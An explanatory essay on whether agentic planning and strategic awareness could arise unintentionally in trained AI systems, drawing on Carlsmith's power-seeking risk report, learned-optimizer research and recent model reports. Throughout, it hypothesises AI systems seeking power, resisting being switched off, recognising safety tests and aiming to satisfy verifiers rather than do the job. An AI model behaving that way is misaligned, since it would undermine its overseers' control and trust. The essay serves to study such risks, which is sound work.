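# How agentic planning and strategic awareness could arise unintended in capable AI systems, and why they may be hard to prevent

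## The claim and the background it needs

Some arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe depend on AI systems having two properties. Agentic planning means making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. Strategic awareness means planning with a model of the world good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the environment. Much of the debate concerns what a system with both properties would do. A prior question is how these properties would arise, and whether they could arise without developers intending them.

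Joseph Carlsmith raised that possibility in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. It is part of a longer argument with six premises about the period up to 2070: (1) people will become able to build highly capable systems with both agentic planning and strategic awareness; (2) they will have strong incentives to do so; (3) safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive; (4) some deployed systems will seek power in ways nobody intended; (5) this will disempower nearly all of humanity; and (6) that outcome will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the probability that all six are true at about 5 per cent in 2021 and at more than 10 per cent a year later.

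The claim about unintended planning is a small part of the second premise, about incentives. Carlsmith holds that planning and strategic awareness "could in principle arise in unexpected ways" even where developers are not explicitly aiming for them, and that they could be difficult to prevent. As worded, the claim is only that this is possible, and he gives it no separate probability. How plausible it is depends a good deal on how developers build these systems.

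### How developers train a network

Nearly all the systems in this debate are neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic that turns an input, such as a stretch of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. The output also depends on the network's weights, the adjustable numbers used in the arithmetic. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence gives an unusually open account of how a family of language models was made. The largest has about 379 billion weights. Before training, the weights are more or less random, and so is the output.

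Developers begin by writing down a loss, a formula that gives one number for how badly the network did. In pretraining, the first stage for a language model, the network reads real text and has to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). If it gave the token that actually came next a probability *p*, the usual loss for that token is −ln *p*. A probability of 20 per cent costs 1.61, a probability of 50 per cent costs 0.69, and certainty costs nothing. The computer then calculates, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. Gradient descent is the procedure of moving each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

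new weight = old weight − (learning rate × slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

The computer then repeats this with the next batch of text. The K2 Team trained their largest model this way on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing, and they credit this stage with most of what the model knows.

The result is a predictor of text, and turning it into an assistant or an agent takes further training. Developers may continue next-token prediction on more carefully chosen material, or train on demonstrations of the behaviour they want, which they call supervised fine-tuning. They also use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. In the K2 Team's version, the model acts in an environment such as an isolated computer, a search engine or a simulated user. A program called a verifier scores the outcome, and an update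 to the weights makes successful behaviour more likely.

Next-token loss and outcome scores measure what a network does, not how it does it. Two networks that assign the same probabilities to the same text get the same loss, even if one relies on memorised phrases and the other works out where a sentence is heading before it begins. Nobody writes the procedure that turns input into output. Gradient descent finds one that scores well, and developers get it as billions of numbers with no explanation of how they work. Carlsmith similarly describes machine learning as a search over systems that do well on some measure of behaviour, where the searchers neither directly control nor understand the objectives of the systems they find.

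Developers influence the search by choosing the network's architecture and training data, and they can also steer it with demonstrations. But they cannot write the network's computation directly, which is why agentic planning and strategic awareness could arise as byproducts of training.

Developers can misspecify even the result they want. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (Hadshar, 2023) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The developers wanted the agent to race, but they rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. It learned to drive in a circle, repeatedly crashing and catching fire, because this scored more than finishing the race. The agent need not have planned this, since trial and error could have led it to the loop.

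### Three reasons to expect planners

Carlsmith does not assume that anyone will need strategically aware planners. Translating languages and classifying proteins do not seem to require them, specialised systems may have little use for planning or strategic awareness, and the dangers might lead buyers to choose other kinds of system. But he gives three reasons to expect strategically aware planners.

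The main reason to build systems with agentic planning and strategic awareness is that these abilities are useful. Planning is a general way to get a particular result in a complicated, unfamiliar setting with little room for trial and error. Much valuable work takes place in such settings, such as bringing a product to market, running a series of experiments or winning a campaign. Strategic awareness is close to an ordinary understanding of the situation and the available ways to reach a goal. A system without either ability could still do many things, but customers would notice what it couldn't do.

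Another reason is that, with the techniques available, building a planner may be the most efficient way to automate a task even when the task doesn't require planning. Carlsmith imagines developers who train a general agent with a broad picture of how the world works and then adapt it to each job with a little extra data, instead of automating jobs one at a time. He adds that training on large amounts of internet text seems a poor way to limit what a system understands about its strategic situation.

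Then there is the possibility that the properties come as byproducts of sophistication, wanted or not.

Carlsmith groups all three under "incentives", an unusual use of the word that he explains with an example. Suppose people will pay well for tables, and the only or cheapest way to make one is from flammable wood. He would say there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if every customer would pay as much or more for one that did not burn. The flammability is a byproduct of using the wood. His 80 per cent for the second premise, conditional on such systems becoming feasible, therefore includes planners that people get without wanting them as well as planners they want. It is not an estimate of how likely the byproduct story is.

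He says his case rests mostly on the usefulness of strategically aware planning, and he would be substantially reassured if planners of this kind turned out to have no special advantage at the tasks people care about. He is also wary of his own intuitions here, because he thinks people have a poor record when they claim that machines will need a certain ability for a task because humans use it. In 2021 he thought it was unclear whether the systems that wrote complex code or played the strategy game StarCraft planned in the relevant sense, even though both tasks seem to call for planning. This doubt accounts for much of the 20 per cent probability he gives to the opposite conclusion.

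### Three routes to a byproduct

The route that has drawn most attention starts from a task that does not look agential, such as predicting text. Carlsmith suggests that if a network is trained hard enough on such a task, its internal computation might come to include making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, based on a broad model of the real world. The designers might not expect this, and might be unable to tell that it had happened. Elsewhere in his report, he suggests that a system may predict events or supply information better if it plans which data to attend to and which lines of reasoning to pursue.

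As Carlsmith acknowledges, this route is not independent of the argument from usefulness. Both the intended and the unintended route depend on planning helping with the task, which gives developers a reason to build it in and lets gradient descent lower the loss by developing it. Evidence about the usefulness of planning therefore bears on both routes, so they are not separate grounds for worry.

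A sophisticated system might also infer a strategically important fact from information in which no human expected it to find one. Carlsmith gives no example, but one could imagine a model that sees only a computer centre's maintenance records and works out from the gaps when nobody is watching. If systems can make such inferences, a model may still learn sensitive facts that its developer removed from the training data.

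In the remaining route, modules that interact in complex and unanticipated ways might together behave like an agent, though nobody designed them to. Carlsmith's report gives this route one sentence, and it is the least developed of the three. It is easy to confuse with a planner that somebody assembles on purpose, which he discusses at more length. For example, a chief executive's strategic work could be divided among several systems. One proposes plans, one predicts their effect on earnings, one predicts whether a panel of judges would find them legal and ethical, and one splits the chosen plan into jobs for others. No single component has the goal of raising earnings within the law, but the the combined system does, as its builders intended. Systems with a similar division of labour now exist. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes an "Agent Swarm" that breaks a complex task into different sub-problems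 and works on them in parallel. Any planning such a swarm does as a whole is there by design, so it is not evidence that agency can arise by accident.

### Unintended and unforeseen

In a footnote, Carlsmith distinguishes unintended behaviour from unforeseen behaviour. The designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, did not foresee its every move, but they intended it to play well. Conversely, if a developer deploys a system despite thinking it quite likely to seek power in some unwelcome way, Carlsmith counts that behaviour as unintended. He admits that the line is not especially principled, and that sometimes there is no fact about what the designers intended because they never considered the situation, as with a robot's reaction to an asteroid impact.

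The distinction between unintended and unanticipated applies to properties as well as behaviour, and it matters more there now than it did in 2021. Carlsmith's sentence about byproducts combines the two ideas, since it concerns properties that developers neither aim for nor anticipate. Specialists have discussed for years the prospect that a network trained on much of the public internet will learn a good deal about AI companies, safety tests and how people switch computers off, so a developer who trains one in 2026 can hardly be surprised if it does. Such knowledge may still be unintended, because the developer did not want it, did not select for it and would have left it out if doing so had no drawbacks. Whether developers can avoid a property they don't want while still getting the capability matters more than whether they anticipated it, because the answer has practical consequences.

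### What is still in question in late 2026

When Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023, it was doubtful whether AI systems pursued goals with any consistency. One of the six researchers she interviewed thought that systems at the time were not goal-directed enough to show real power-seeking, and was unsure how much that would change. Developers have since set out to make AI systems more goal-directed.

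*GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a model trained with reinforcement learning in three successive stages, for reasoning, agentic work and general use. It describes the algorithms for the agentic stage as "specifically optimized to improve the model's planning and self-correction capabilities". In one test, the model ran a simulated vending-machine business for a year and was scored on its final bank balance. It finished with $4,432, which the paper presents as a sign of long-term planning and resource management. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports reinforcement learning on agentic tasks that run to a million tokens. The K2 Team adds records of agents at work to the training data well before reinforcement learning, as soon as it starts to extend the model's context window. According to *Environments as Scaffold* (2026), developers of agents for long tasks typically use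 supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. *MLExpert* (2026) cites AgentFlow, a method that optimizes an agent's planning policy directly.

So it is now largely settled that some developers want to build planners, as Carlsmith expected. When a company trains for, tests for and advertises planning, that planning is intended rather than a byproduct.

These efforts also count a little against the strongest form of the byproduct claim. Researchers at Adobe and the University of California, Los Angeles, report in *Tev* (2026) that open-source models still struggle with tasks lasting hours or days, and they blame the lack of training data and of a working training method. To address this, they built 1,170 task environments that reward an agent for partial progress as well as for finishing. There would have been less need for this work if competence at long tasks had come from scale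 alone. But this evidence concerns staying on course for hours. It leaves open whether a network that predicts text plans a sentence or two ahead, or does something more ambitious that its output does not reveal.

Three questions remain now that developers deliberately train systems to plan. One is whether these systems also plan towards ends that nobody set. A verifier that scores outcomes cannot distinguish an agent that aims to do the job from one that aims to satisfy the verifier, as long as both pass. So even when developers know that a system will plan, they can be much less sure what goal it will plan towards.

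Another concerns systems that are meant only to predict or advise. The evidence here is getting harder to interpret because pretraining data has changed. The largest of the five pretraining datasets that the K2 Team released, at 8.37 terabytes, consists of text about reasoning, planning and games along with rewritten material, and about 10 trillion of the tokens they prepared for pretraining are synthetic. If a network plans internally after pretraining on this data alone, we can't conclude that predicting ordinary text was enough to produce the planning. Older and smaller networks are cleaner test cases, but they are less like the systems people worry about.

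The last question is whether strategic awareness could arise without anyone intending it. Developers publish methods for improving planning, but none of the 2026 accounts above lists as an aim a model that understands its own position, recognizes when someone is testing it, or can work out what would happen if it resisted being switched off. Yet the same training rewards an agent for understanding companies, computers and the people who run them, and a model with that general understanding has most of what it needs to understand its own situation.

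## What counts as agentic planning and strategic awareness

Whether planning can arise by accident depends on what counts as planning. Under some definitions, almost any device that responds to its surroundings is an agent. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes a technical standard that defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals. A thermostat senses the temperature and switches the heating on, so it fits this definition if a temperature setting counts as a goal. But we can predict very little about what a system will do next from knowing that it is an agent in this sense.

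Carlsmith emphasises planning partly because he wants a narrower concept, for systems to which an argument about the usefulness of power could apply. People will say a microwave is trying to warm their food, but hardly anyone would say it is planning to.

### A model and a way of choosing

Carlsmith's central example of agentic planning is a certain kind of human thinking, such as working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cutting it down. He describes this as having two parts. One is a model of the world that links possible actions to their outcomes, for example that a cut on this side will bring the tree down on the shed. The other is a way of choosing actions by how well their outcomes meet some criterion, such as leaving the shed standing. Someone who understands how trees fall but swings the axe at random isn't planning, and neither is someone who always cuts on the north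 side because his father did.

Decision theory has an exact version of this idea. The planner gives every possible outcome a value and scores each plan by its expected value:

score of a plan = sum, over all outcomes, of (probability of the outcome under the plan × value of the outcome)

Suppose a traveller in New York gives a value of 10 to reaching San Francisco tonight and 4 to reaching it tomorrow. A direct flight with a 90 per cent chance of arriving tonight has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, while a connecting flight with a 60 per cent chance has an expected value of 7.6. A traveller who maximises expected value books the direct flight. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) links a widely used textbook account of intelligent agents to this formal model of expected-value maximisation. Carlsmith's standard for planning is looser. It also covers a traveller who books the first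 flight that looks good enough, and a program that works backwards from the desired result to the steps that would produce it.

People dispute whether human brains really consult a model and rank outcomes, and Carlsmith leaves that open. He requires a system's cognition to be close enough to this description to justify the same predictions. If the airline cancels the flight, we expect the traveller to look for another flight or a train. We can predict this even if we have never seen them in that position, because we know where they want to go and roughly what they know about transport. If they turn up at the wrong airport, we explain it by a false belief rather than a change of destination. For an agentic planner, such predictions and explanations should work whatever algorithm it runs and however it stores information.

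This sounds like the view the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). For Dennett, a thing has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts a wide range of its behaviour. But Carlsmith's wording also concerns what happens inside the system. He thinks it is an open question whether some game-playing programs plan, even though their play can be observed. The internal process matters because it may determine what the system does in new situations. This is a reason to look for planning inside a network, and researchers who do so use narrower experimental criteria.

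### What a planner does not need

The definition covers a wide range of systems, because Carlsmith leaves out many features that people associate with artificial agents. A planner doesn't need an explicit objective function (a formula in the system that scores outcomes), and it doesn't have to maximise expected utility. Its objectives may be complicated or short-term, and they may change with the circumstances. It doesn't have to plan all the time, either. People plan holidays but pull their hands off a hot stove by reflex, and a system could likewise plan in some situations and merely react in others. It might have no objective at all until someone gives it a task.

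The system also doesn't need a robot body or any other particular means of acting. A system that can only answer questions may qualify, even if it learns nothing after training. It may consist of parts that do no planning on their own, like the automated chief executive that Carlsmith imagines. Its plans can concern its own processing, such as which part of a problem to devote computation to. An observer may find it hard to tell that the system is planning.

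These allowances make it easier for a network to become a planner by accident, but also make such a planner less alarming. A text predictor that worked out the end of a sentence before starting it might qualify, but would have no obvious use for money or allies. An accidental planner might also fail to meet two of the further conditions that *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (Carlsmith, 2025) lists for dangerous behaviour. The system must care about consequences over a long enough period to gain power and use it, and seeking power must be the best choice given its other motives and options.

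### Fires, squirrels and game-playing programs

A thermostat is not a planner because it has no model of what heating does. It compares the room's temperature with its setting and closes a switch. If someone wired the switch to an air conditioner by mistake, the thermostat would keep cooling a cold room, because it doesn't predict the result. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) uses different criteria but also puts the thermostat below its minimum for an agent, because the device senses the effects of its switching but cannot revise anything in response.

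Forest fires are a harder test for many definitions. Carlsmith takes the example from Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI and uses fires to show that something can reliably bring about an outcome without being an agent. A fire spreads round a lake, and it crosses a road when the wind carries embers over. Nothing in the fire represents the trees beyond the road, though someone who looked only at results might say that it overcomes obstacles in order to burn the forest. Planners also often accept a worse position now for a better one later, whereas a fire never spares a patch of scrub in order to reach a larger wood the next day.

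Agentic planning also requires more than having a model. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) describes "model-based reflex agents", which add a simple internal model to their if-then rules. A robot vacuum cleaner could work this way, recording which rooms it has cleaned and always moving to the nearest one left, without ever comparing the outcomes of different actions. The kind of agency that the paper defends requires a system to make such comparisons and choose the option that best advances its goals. This is very close to Carlsmith's definition.

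A squirrel that buries nuts for the winter is a less clear case. It looks like it is saving, and if saving requires planning, then the squirrel plans. Carlsmith uses the example to warn against such arguments, and he thinks it is unclear how much planning many animal behaviours involve. The squirrel may simply have an inherited routine that the season triggers. We could test this by watching what it does when burying no longer helps. We would suspect a routine if it went through the same motions on a concrete floor and left the nut in plain view, but a routine would be a less convincing explanation if it moved its store uphill as flood water rose. Even a pure routine puts the nuts in useful places, because natural selection favoured squirrels that had it, and this doesn't require any squirrel to have foreseen the winter.

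Game-playing programs raise the same problem. MuZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learns a model of a game such as chess or Go. To choose a move, it tries out sequences of moves in this model and estimates how good the resulting positions are. Carlsmith considers this a clear case of agentic planning. He is unsure about AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, which carries out complex and flexible strategies over long games. AlphaStar doesn't run a separate search of this kind when it plays, but uses a trained network to turn what it has observed into the next action. The network might represent the long-term consequences of its options internally, or it might have learned an enormous number of good responses. *Validity Is What You Need* gives the textbook account, in which an agent learns a policy, a rule that gives the best action in each state. A good enough policy can produce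 intelligent play with or without planning.

A network that only performs simple steps may still count as planning. Carlsmith notes that all complex cognition, including a person's thinking about how to get to New York, consists of many much simpler steps.

### Writing a plan and carrying one out

Carlsmith also imagines giving GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, a prompt that introduces an excellent business plan. Suppose the model responds with a plan for a chain of bakeries, with a budget and a timetable. The text contains an objective, steps towards it and considerable business knowledge. But the objective is part of the imagined business, and as far as anyone can tell from the text, the model wrote it because it was a likely continuation of the prompt. To qualify as a planner, the model would have to select its output to promote some objective of its own. In 2025 Carlsmith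 made the same point about language models in general, which may write a decent business plan without predicting the effects of the text or comparing them with other possible effects.

A planner could also produce the same page of text. If a model chose the opening paragraph to suit an ending it had already worked out, it would be planning the document. It would be planning to affect a person if it chose the wording most likely to please the reader. Neither kind of planning aims at running bakeries, and the text alone would not show whether either had occurred.

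Philosophers of action have a related puzzle about how a plan has to cause what follows. Donald Davidson argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that a person acts for a reason when a desire, together with a belief about how to satisfy it, causes what they do. In a standard counterexample, a man at a party intends to drop his glass to create a distraction, and the thought makes him so nervous that his hand shakes and the glass falls. His intention caused the result he wanted, but he did not drop the glass on purpose.

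A language model's written plan raises a similar problem. The plan becomes part of the model's input and can influence every later word, but this may only be because text that follows a plan in the training data usually describes someone carrying it out. Philosophers haven't agreed on what the right kind of causation is. Carlsmith's standard avoids this problem by testing whether the system behaves as predicted. If the bakeries' flour supplier goes bankrupt, a system that is pursuing the objective should look for another. This test isn't decisive, because a system that only predicts text well could do the same by imitating a competent manager. But if the system keeps finding suppliers whatever goes wrong, the difference between pursuing the objective and imitating someone who does may no longer matter for predicting what it will do.

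Carrying out a plan also takes some persistence. Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention differs from a desire because it settles what to do. Someone who has decided to get a drink, rather than merely wanting one, will normally stick to the decision until there is a reason to reconsider, and will work out how to get it. Carlsmith's later account separates the ability to plan from behaviour that planning drives, and similarly requires the system to be coherent enough over time to carry out the plan it chose. People often fall short of this, for example when they resolve to go to the gym every day and don't, and a chatbot that writes a good plan in every conversation but never returns to any of them falls further short.

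Developers can supply the missing persistence by building a larger system around the model. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes the inhabitants of Smallville, a simulated town. Each is built around a language model and has files that record its beliefs, desires, plans and observations in natural language. The program feeds important memories from each day into the model, which writes a plan for the next day that the character uses to help choose what to do. In a chat window, the same plan would only be text. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) similarly contrasts a model that only maps prompts to responses with an agent that runs such a model in a persistent loop of perception, reasoning and action.

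A language model may not qualify as a planner even if a system that contains it does. In 2021 Carlsmith thought that AI systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. By 2025 he thought that existing AI agents could plan, that their planning drove their behavior and that they were coherent enough to carry out their plans, "at least in weak forms".

### What strategic awareness adds

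A planner has strategic awareness if its models represent the effects of gaining or keeping power accurately enough. Carlsmith's test is whether the system could use its models to answer, about as well as humans can, what would happen if it had more computing power and what would happen if it resisted being switched off. Strategic awareness comes in degrees. To answer the second question, a system needs some idea of who could switch it off, how they would react to resistance and whether they could cut off its electricity anyway.

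AlphaGo plans very well but has no strategic awareness. More computing power would let it examine more moves, but its model covers only the Go board, so it cannot represent the computer it runs on or a person who might unplug it. Carlsmith thinks that self-driving cars also lack strategic awareness, although he counts various self-driving cars as planners. As he understood them in 2021, they combined route maps with short-term predictions of behaviour on the road, but he hadn't investigated how they worked.

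A question answerer that has read about data centres, office politics and the history of coups may give excellent answers to both test questions. But if it doesn't use this knowledge to choose what it does, it is not strategically aware on Carlsmith's definition. Strategic awareness in the full sense therefore requires planning, although a system can plan without strategic awareness or have strategic knowledge without planning.

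The requirement is there because knowledge about power doesn't affect behaviour by itself. A historian may understand how a colonel took over the radio station and never think of doing anything similar. Even a planner may leave such knowledge unused. In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith makes it a separate condition that the system actually considers plans for seeking power, and he notes that its search may not include them. Still, a system can need little change to start using what it knows. A developer who takes a question answerer that already knows about power and runs it in a loop, with tools and a task, may turn it into a planner without teaching it anything new about power.

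Strategic awareness overlaps with situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. A model can know that it is a language model in a safety test, and which company trained it, without knowing what it could do with more computing power. Another system might understand armies and markets very well, and be able to work out what a general would gain from a larger computer, without knowing that it is itself a program. But to answer Carlsmith's questions about itself, that system would need to know at least that it runs on computers and that people can turn it off. His definition doesn't mention such knowledge, though the "I" in both questions seems to require some of it.

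A system's insight into its own mind is less important. People can pursue a promotion without understanding why they want it, and a system could plan to avoid being switched off without being able to report its objectives or explain how it reached its decision. Neither definition mentions consciousness, so a system with no experiences could meet both. Carlsmith thinks that planning and strategic awareness may go together with properties that give a system moral status, but he treats this as a separate question.

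### Are the concepts too vague?

Neither definition sets a precise threshold, so people can disagree about how closely a system's cognition must resemble human planning and how accurate a planner's models must be about power. Several reviewers made this complaint in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021), a collection of reviews that Open Philanthropy solicited. The philosopher David Thorstad wanted more clarity about agentic planning and about how much a strategically aware system has to understand. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, wanted a clearer account of strategic awareness, and the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel was wary of relying on the notion of objectives. Reviewers with very different estimates of the risk shared the complaint. Thorstad put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 0.00002 per cent, and Lifland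 at about 30 per cent.

The terminology is unsettled. *Validity Is What You Need* says that the meanings of "agent" and "intelligent" keep evolving. Whether AI systems have beliefs at all is also disputed. One reason for doubt, given in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), is that a language model may answer inconsistently when the user or the prompt changes. This matters for planning because a model of the world that changes with the wording of a question is a poor basis for predicting what a system will do. The paper also cites the view that whether AI systems have stable beliefs is largely an empirical matter, to be settled case by case.

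People may use a weak concept of planning when they argue that planners are coming and a strong one when they predict how planners will behave. MuZero and various self-driving cars are planners on Carlsmith's definition, which makes planning look common, but we wouldn't infer from this that a self-driving car will try to stop its owner from selling it. Vagueness alone would not be a serious problem. Carlsmith defends the word "intelligence" by pointing out that a mansion can be better to live in than a shack, even though houses can be good in many different ways.

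Carlsmith recognises the danger and says unclear abstractions of this kind are one of the most likely ways his argument could mislead. He needs it to be true that we should expect a system to seek power by default if it is planning towards problematic objectives in some situation, power would promote those objectives there, and its models put it in a position to recognise this. He has tried to define his concepts so that such predictions hold, but he concedes that the predictions may fail for weak enough versions of the concepts, and that it is possible to confuse the weak and strong versions when arguing.

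Building the predictions into the definitions prevents the confusion, because a system for which the predictions fail was never an agentic planner in the required sense. But it also makes it harder to show that any particular system is one. When GLM-5 ran its simulated vending-machine business for a year, it showed competence at one long task. That is not enough to show that it would recognise and use a source of power that nobody had trained it to use.

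Carlsmith replies that the concepts are useful even in their present state and that it isn't obvious how to do without them. He expects people to improve them as they become familiar with advanced systems. He also sketches an argument that avoids vague words such as "planning" and "objective". If a system brings about a certain type of outcome in a wide range of complex circumstances, and we have reason to think it will continue to do so in a new situation where power would help, then we should expect it to seek power there. This version depends on whether the behaviour will carry over to the new situation. Carlsmith accepts that the case is weaker if developers trained the system to get results without visibly seeking power. He thinks the argument is strongest when it relies on expecting something like agentic planning to develop.

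He seems right about this, because planning would explain why behaviour carries over to new situations. A system that has only learned good responses may have nothing useful to do when none of them fits. One that predicts the outcomes of its actions can find a new way to the same result. For the same reason, anyone who claims that a system plans should say which predictions they mean. A network may work out the end of a sentence before starting to write it, but that is only weak evidence that an agent built on the network would look for another way to finish its task after losing access to a server.

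## Why training for results might produce planners

Developers score what a network does and leave the method open. The main argument for expecting accidental planners starts from this fact and has three premises:

1. Systems do many tasks better if they predict the consequences of their options and choose among them.
2. Training keeps whatever internal computation improves results, whether or not anyone intended it.
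3. Large networks can represent this kind of computation, and training can find it.

Networks will therefore tend to plan if developers optimize them hard enough. This is only a tendency, because even if planning would improve results, training could instead produce a method that improves them just as much with less computation.

### A table of routes and a road map

Suppose a network has to direct drivers between 1,000 places. It could store a table with a route for every pair of start and destination. Each of the 1,000 places has 999 possible destinations, so the table needs 999,000 routes. Or it could store a road map and a routine that searches the map for the shortest route. If four roads lead out of each place, the map has 4,000 entries, and the search routine is the same for every journey.

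The difference grows with the area. For 2,000 places, the table needs 3,998,000 routes, while the map only doubles to 8,000 entries. The map is also easier to correct. If a bridge closes, every route over it in the table becomes wrong, but only one entry per direction has to be deleted from the map, and the next search will find a way round. A network with a map and a search routine can also answer questions about pairs of places that never came up in training.

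The disadvantage of searching is the computation it takes at run time. A table needs one look-up per journey, while a search may have to examine hundreds of places and then repeat much the same work for the next driver. If nearly everyone asks about the same fifty journeys, it is more efficient to memorise those fifty.

There are also compact methods that don't search. A rule such as "take the main road that points most directly towards the destination" needs very little storage or computation. It works for most journeys but fails when a river is in the way. So the example shows that memorising everything is wasteful, but not that a network under pressure to be compact will learn to plan.

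### Learned optimizers

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) examined when training might produce a network that is itself an optimizer. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it isn't an optimizer, because only its designer searched for a shape that would work.

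Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. If the trained network also searches by some criterion, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer, or learned optimizer. The term refers to the algorithm the network runs, not a separate agent inside it.

Learned optimizers and agentic planners overlap but are not the same. Carlsmith's planners don't need the explicit objective that a learned optimizer has. A learned optimizer might search for the reading of an ambiguous sentence that best fits the context, which involves no plan and no prediction of any action's effects.

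Hubinger and colleagues use a small model to explain why varied tasks might favour search. Suppose there are *N* situations and each needs a completely different policy. Training has a total of *P* bits of optimization to spend, where each bit halves the set of candidates. The network can do *x* bits of searching for itself in each situation, and it takes *f*(*x*) bits of training to produce a network that can do this. The rest of the training goes into tuning the network's responses, and has to cover all *N* situations. The total optimization that each situation receives is therefore:

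(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

The benefit of tuning shrinks as *N* grows, but the network can use its search ability in every situation. The model assumes that training arrives at the *x* that maximizes the total.

Hubinger and colleagues don't specify *f*, but we can see how the model behaves if *f*(*x*) = *x*² and *P* = 10,000. With 10 situations, the best value of *x* is 5, which gives each situation 1,002.5 bits. Tuning alone gives 1,000, so search hardly matters. With 1,000 situations, it is best to use all the training to develop the ability to search, which gives each situation 100 bits instead of 10.

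They describe this as a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The most important one for this argument is that nothing the network learns for one situation helps in another. This leaves out rules of thumb, the main alternative to planning, because a good rule of thumb helps in many situations.

A bias towards simple solutions should also favour search, because a search routine can be a short description of a complicated policy. Suppose a training process strongly prefers short programs and trains a network on one long maze. A general procedure for solving mazes may be shorter than the full list of turns, so the process might produce a network that can solve any maze after seeing only one. Search is also more likely to arise in a network that can store intermediate results, because this gives it more time to complete a search.

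Developers can make learned optimizers less likely by penalising running time, keeping the task narrow, or building in a search routine so that the network has less need to learn one.

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that training generally favoured heuristics over search, because developers of many models used far more computation to train them than to run them. They saw chess, Go and shogi as exceptions, since the best programs for those games relied on a search routine that programmers had written. Language models now often write out long working before they answer. This gives them more computation at run time and somewhere to keep intermediate results, so the balance has probably moved towards search. But some of that search happens in text that people can read, so they are more likely to notice it than planning inside the network.

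### Whether training can find a planner

A network has to be large enough to represent a model and a search routine. But a larger network can also memorise more answers, so increasing its size could make it more or less likely to become an optimizer. Architecture also matters, because a system that learns the right output for each input separately, like the table of routes, will never become an optimizer however long it trains.

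Even if a network could represent a planner, training might not produce one. Gradient descent moves in small steps, and each step normally has to improve the score. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a search algorithm may not help until a large part of it is in place, so the partial versions that training would have to pass through may score badly even if the complete algorithm would score very well. They call this the problem of reachability.

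The driving example suggests that planning can sometimes develop gradually, because looking one junction ahead is a little better than not looking, and looking two ahead is better still. But we can't assume that every kind of planning can develop through steps that are each useful. How often training produces planning without such steps is an empirical question, which experiments on Sokoban-playing networks and rhyming language models have begun to address. A planner also needs a world model to search, so it matters whether general competence requires one, as one theorem suggests.

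### What evolution shows

Carlsmith quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worries that consequentialism may be "a convergent or default outcome of optimizing anything hard enough". Yudkowsky uses the word to mean choosing actions by their predicted consequences, not the moral theory. This is close to what Carlsmith calls planning. His example is natural selection, which has no foresight and favours whatever reproduces, yet eventually produced humans, who can imagine a future and work out how to reach it.

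Hubinger and colleagues use the same example and contrast humans with plants. Evolution tuned a plant's responses directly, and the plant just carries them out. Humans can work out what to do in entirely new surroundings and do things with no evolutionary precedent, such as building computers. They also pursue goals other than spreading their genes, as when they decide not to have children. But the researchers say in a footnote that they don't expect the analogy to hold up under intense scrutiny. They offer it as an illustration and, to some extent, an existence proof.

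Human evolution shows that a process which selects only for results can produce planners. It is much weaker evidence that planners are the default outcome. Bacteria, plants and fungi have evolved for as long as we have, and there is little sign that they plan. We also can't treat humans as a random sample of what selection produces, because only a species that can reason could ask whether selection tends to produce planners.

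Evolution and machine learning also differ. Genes build a brain indirectly, from a relatively short genetic code, which favours compact general procedures over long lists of responses. Hubinger and colleagues note that gradient descent sets the weights directly, without this constraint. Carlsmith adds that chimpanzees did not deliberately steer human evolution, whereas developers can control many aspects of training. Ben Garfinkel was sceptical about the analogy in his review of Carlsmith's report. However, one difference makes accidental planners more likely in AI, because a language model learns from trillions of words, many of them by people who were planning, while evolution had no examples of planning to copy.

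If we take the analogy with evolution seriously, it suggests that accidental planners would plan over fairly short periods. A child whose only aim was to reproduce would need to work out that stubbing a toe might slightly reduce its chances twenty years later, so it is much easier for the child to dislike pain. The discussion of *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* adds, more generally, that selection acts on consequences that have already happened, whereas a planner must predict the consequences of each option, and chaos limits how far ahead it can do this. Selection for distant results may therefore produce creatures that plan over short periods towards simple goals.

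### Whether heuristics are enough

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines a machine made of a huge number of reflexes. If it is in the hallway, it moves north. If it is in the kitchen with its hands by its legs, it raises them to its waist. Grace expects that someone could build one that reliably tidies a house, or one that runs a person's social media. It would not look for new ways to tidy the house, and nothing in its design would push it to become more of a planner. In 2022, she guessed that machine learning was producing systems more like this than like maximizers of a utility function.

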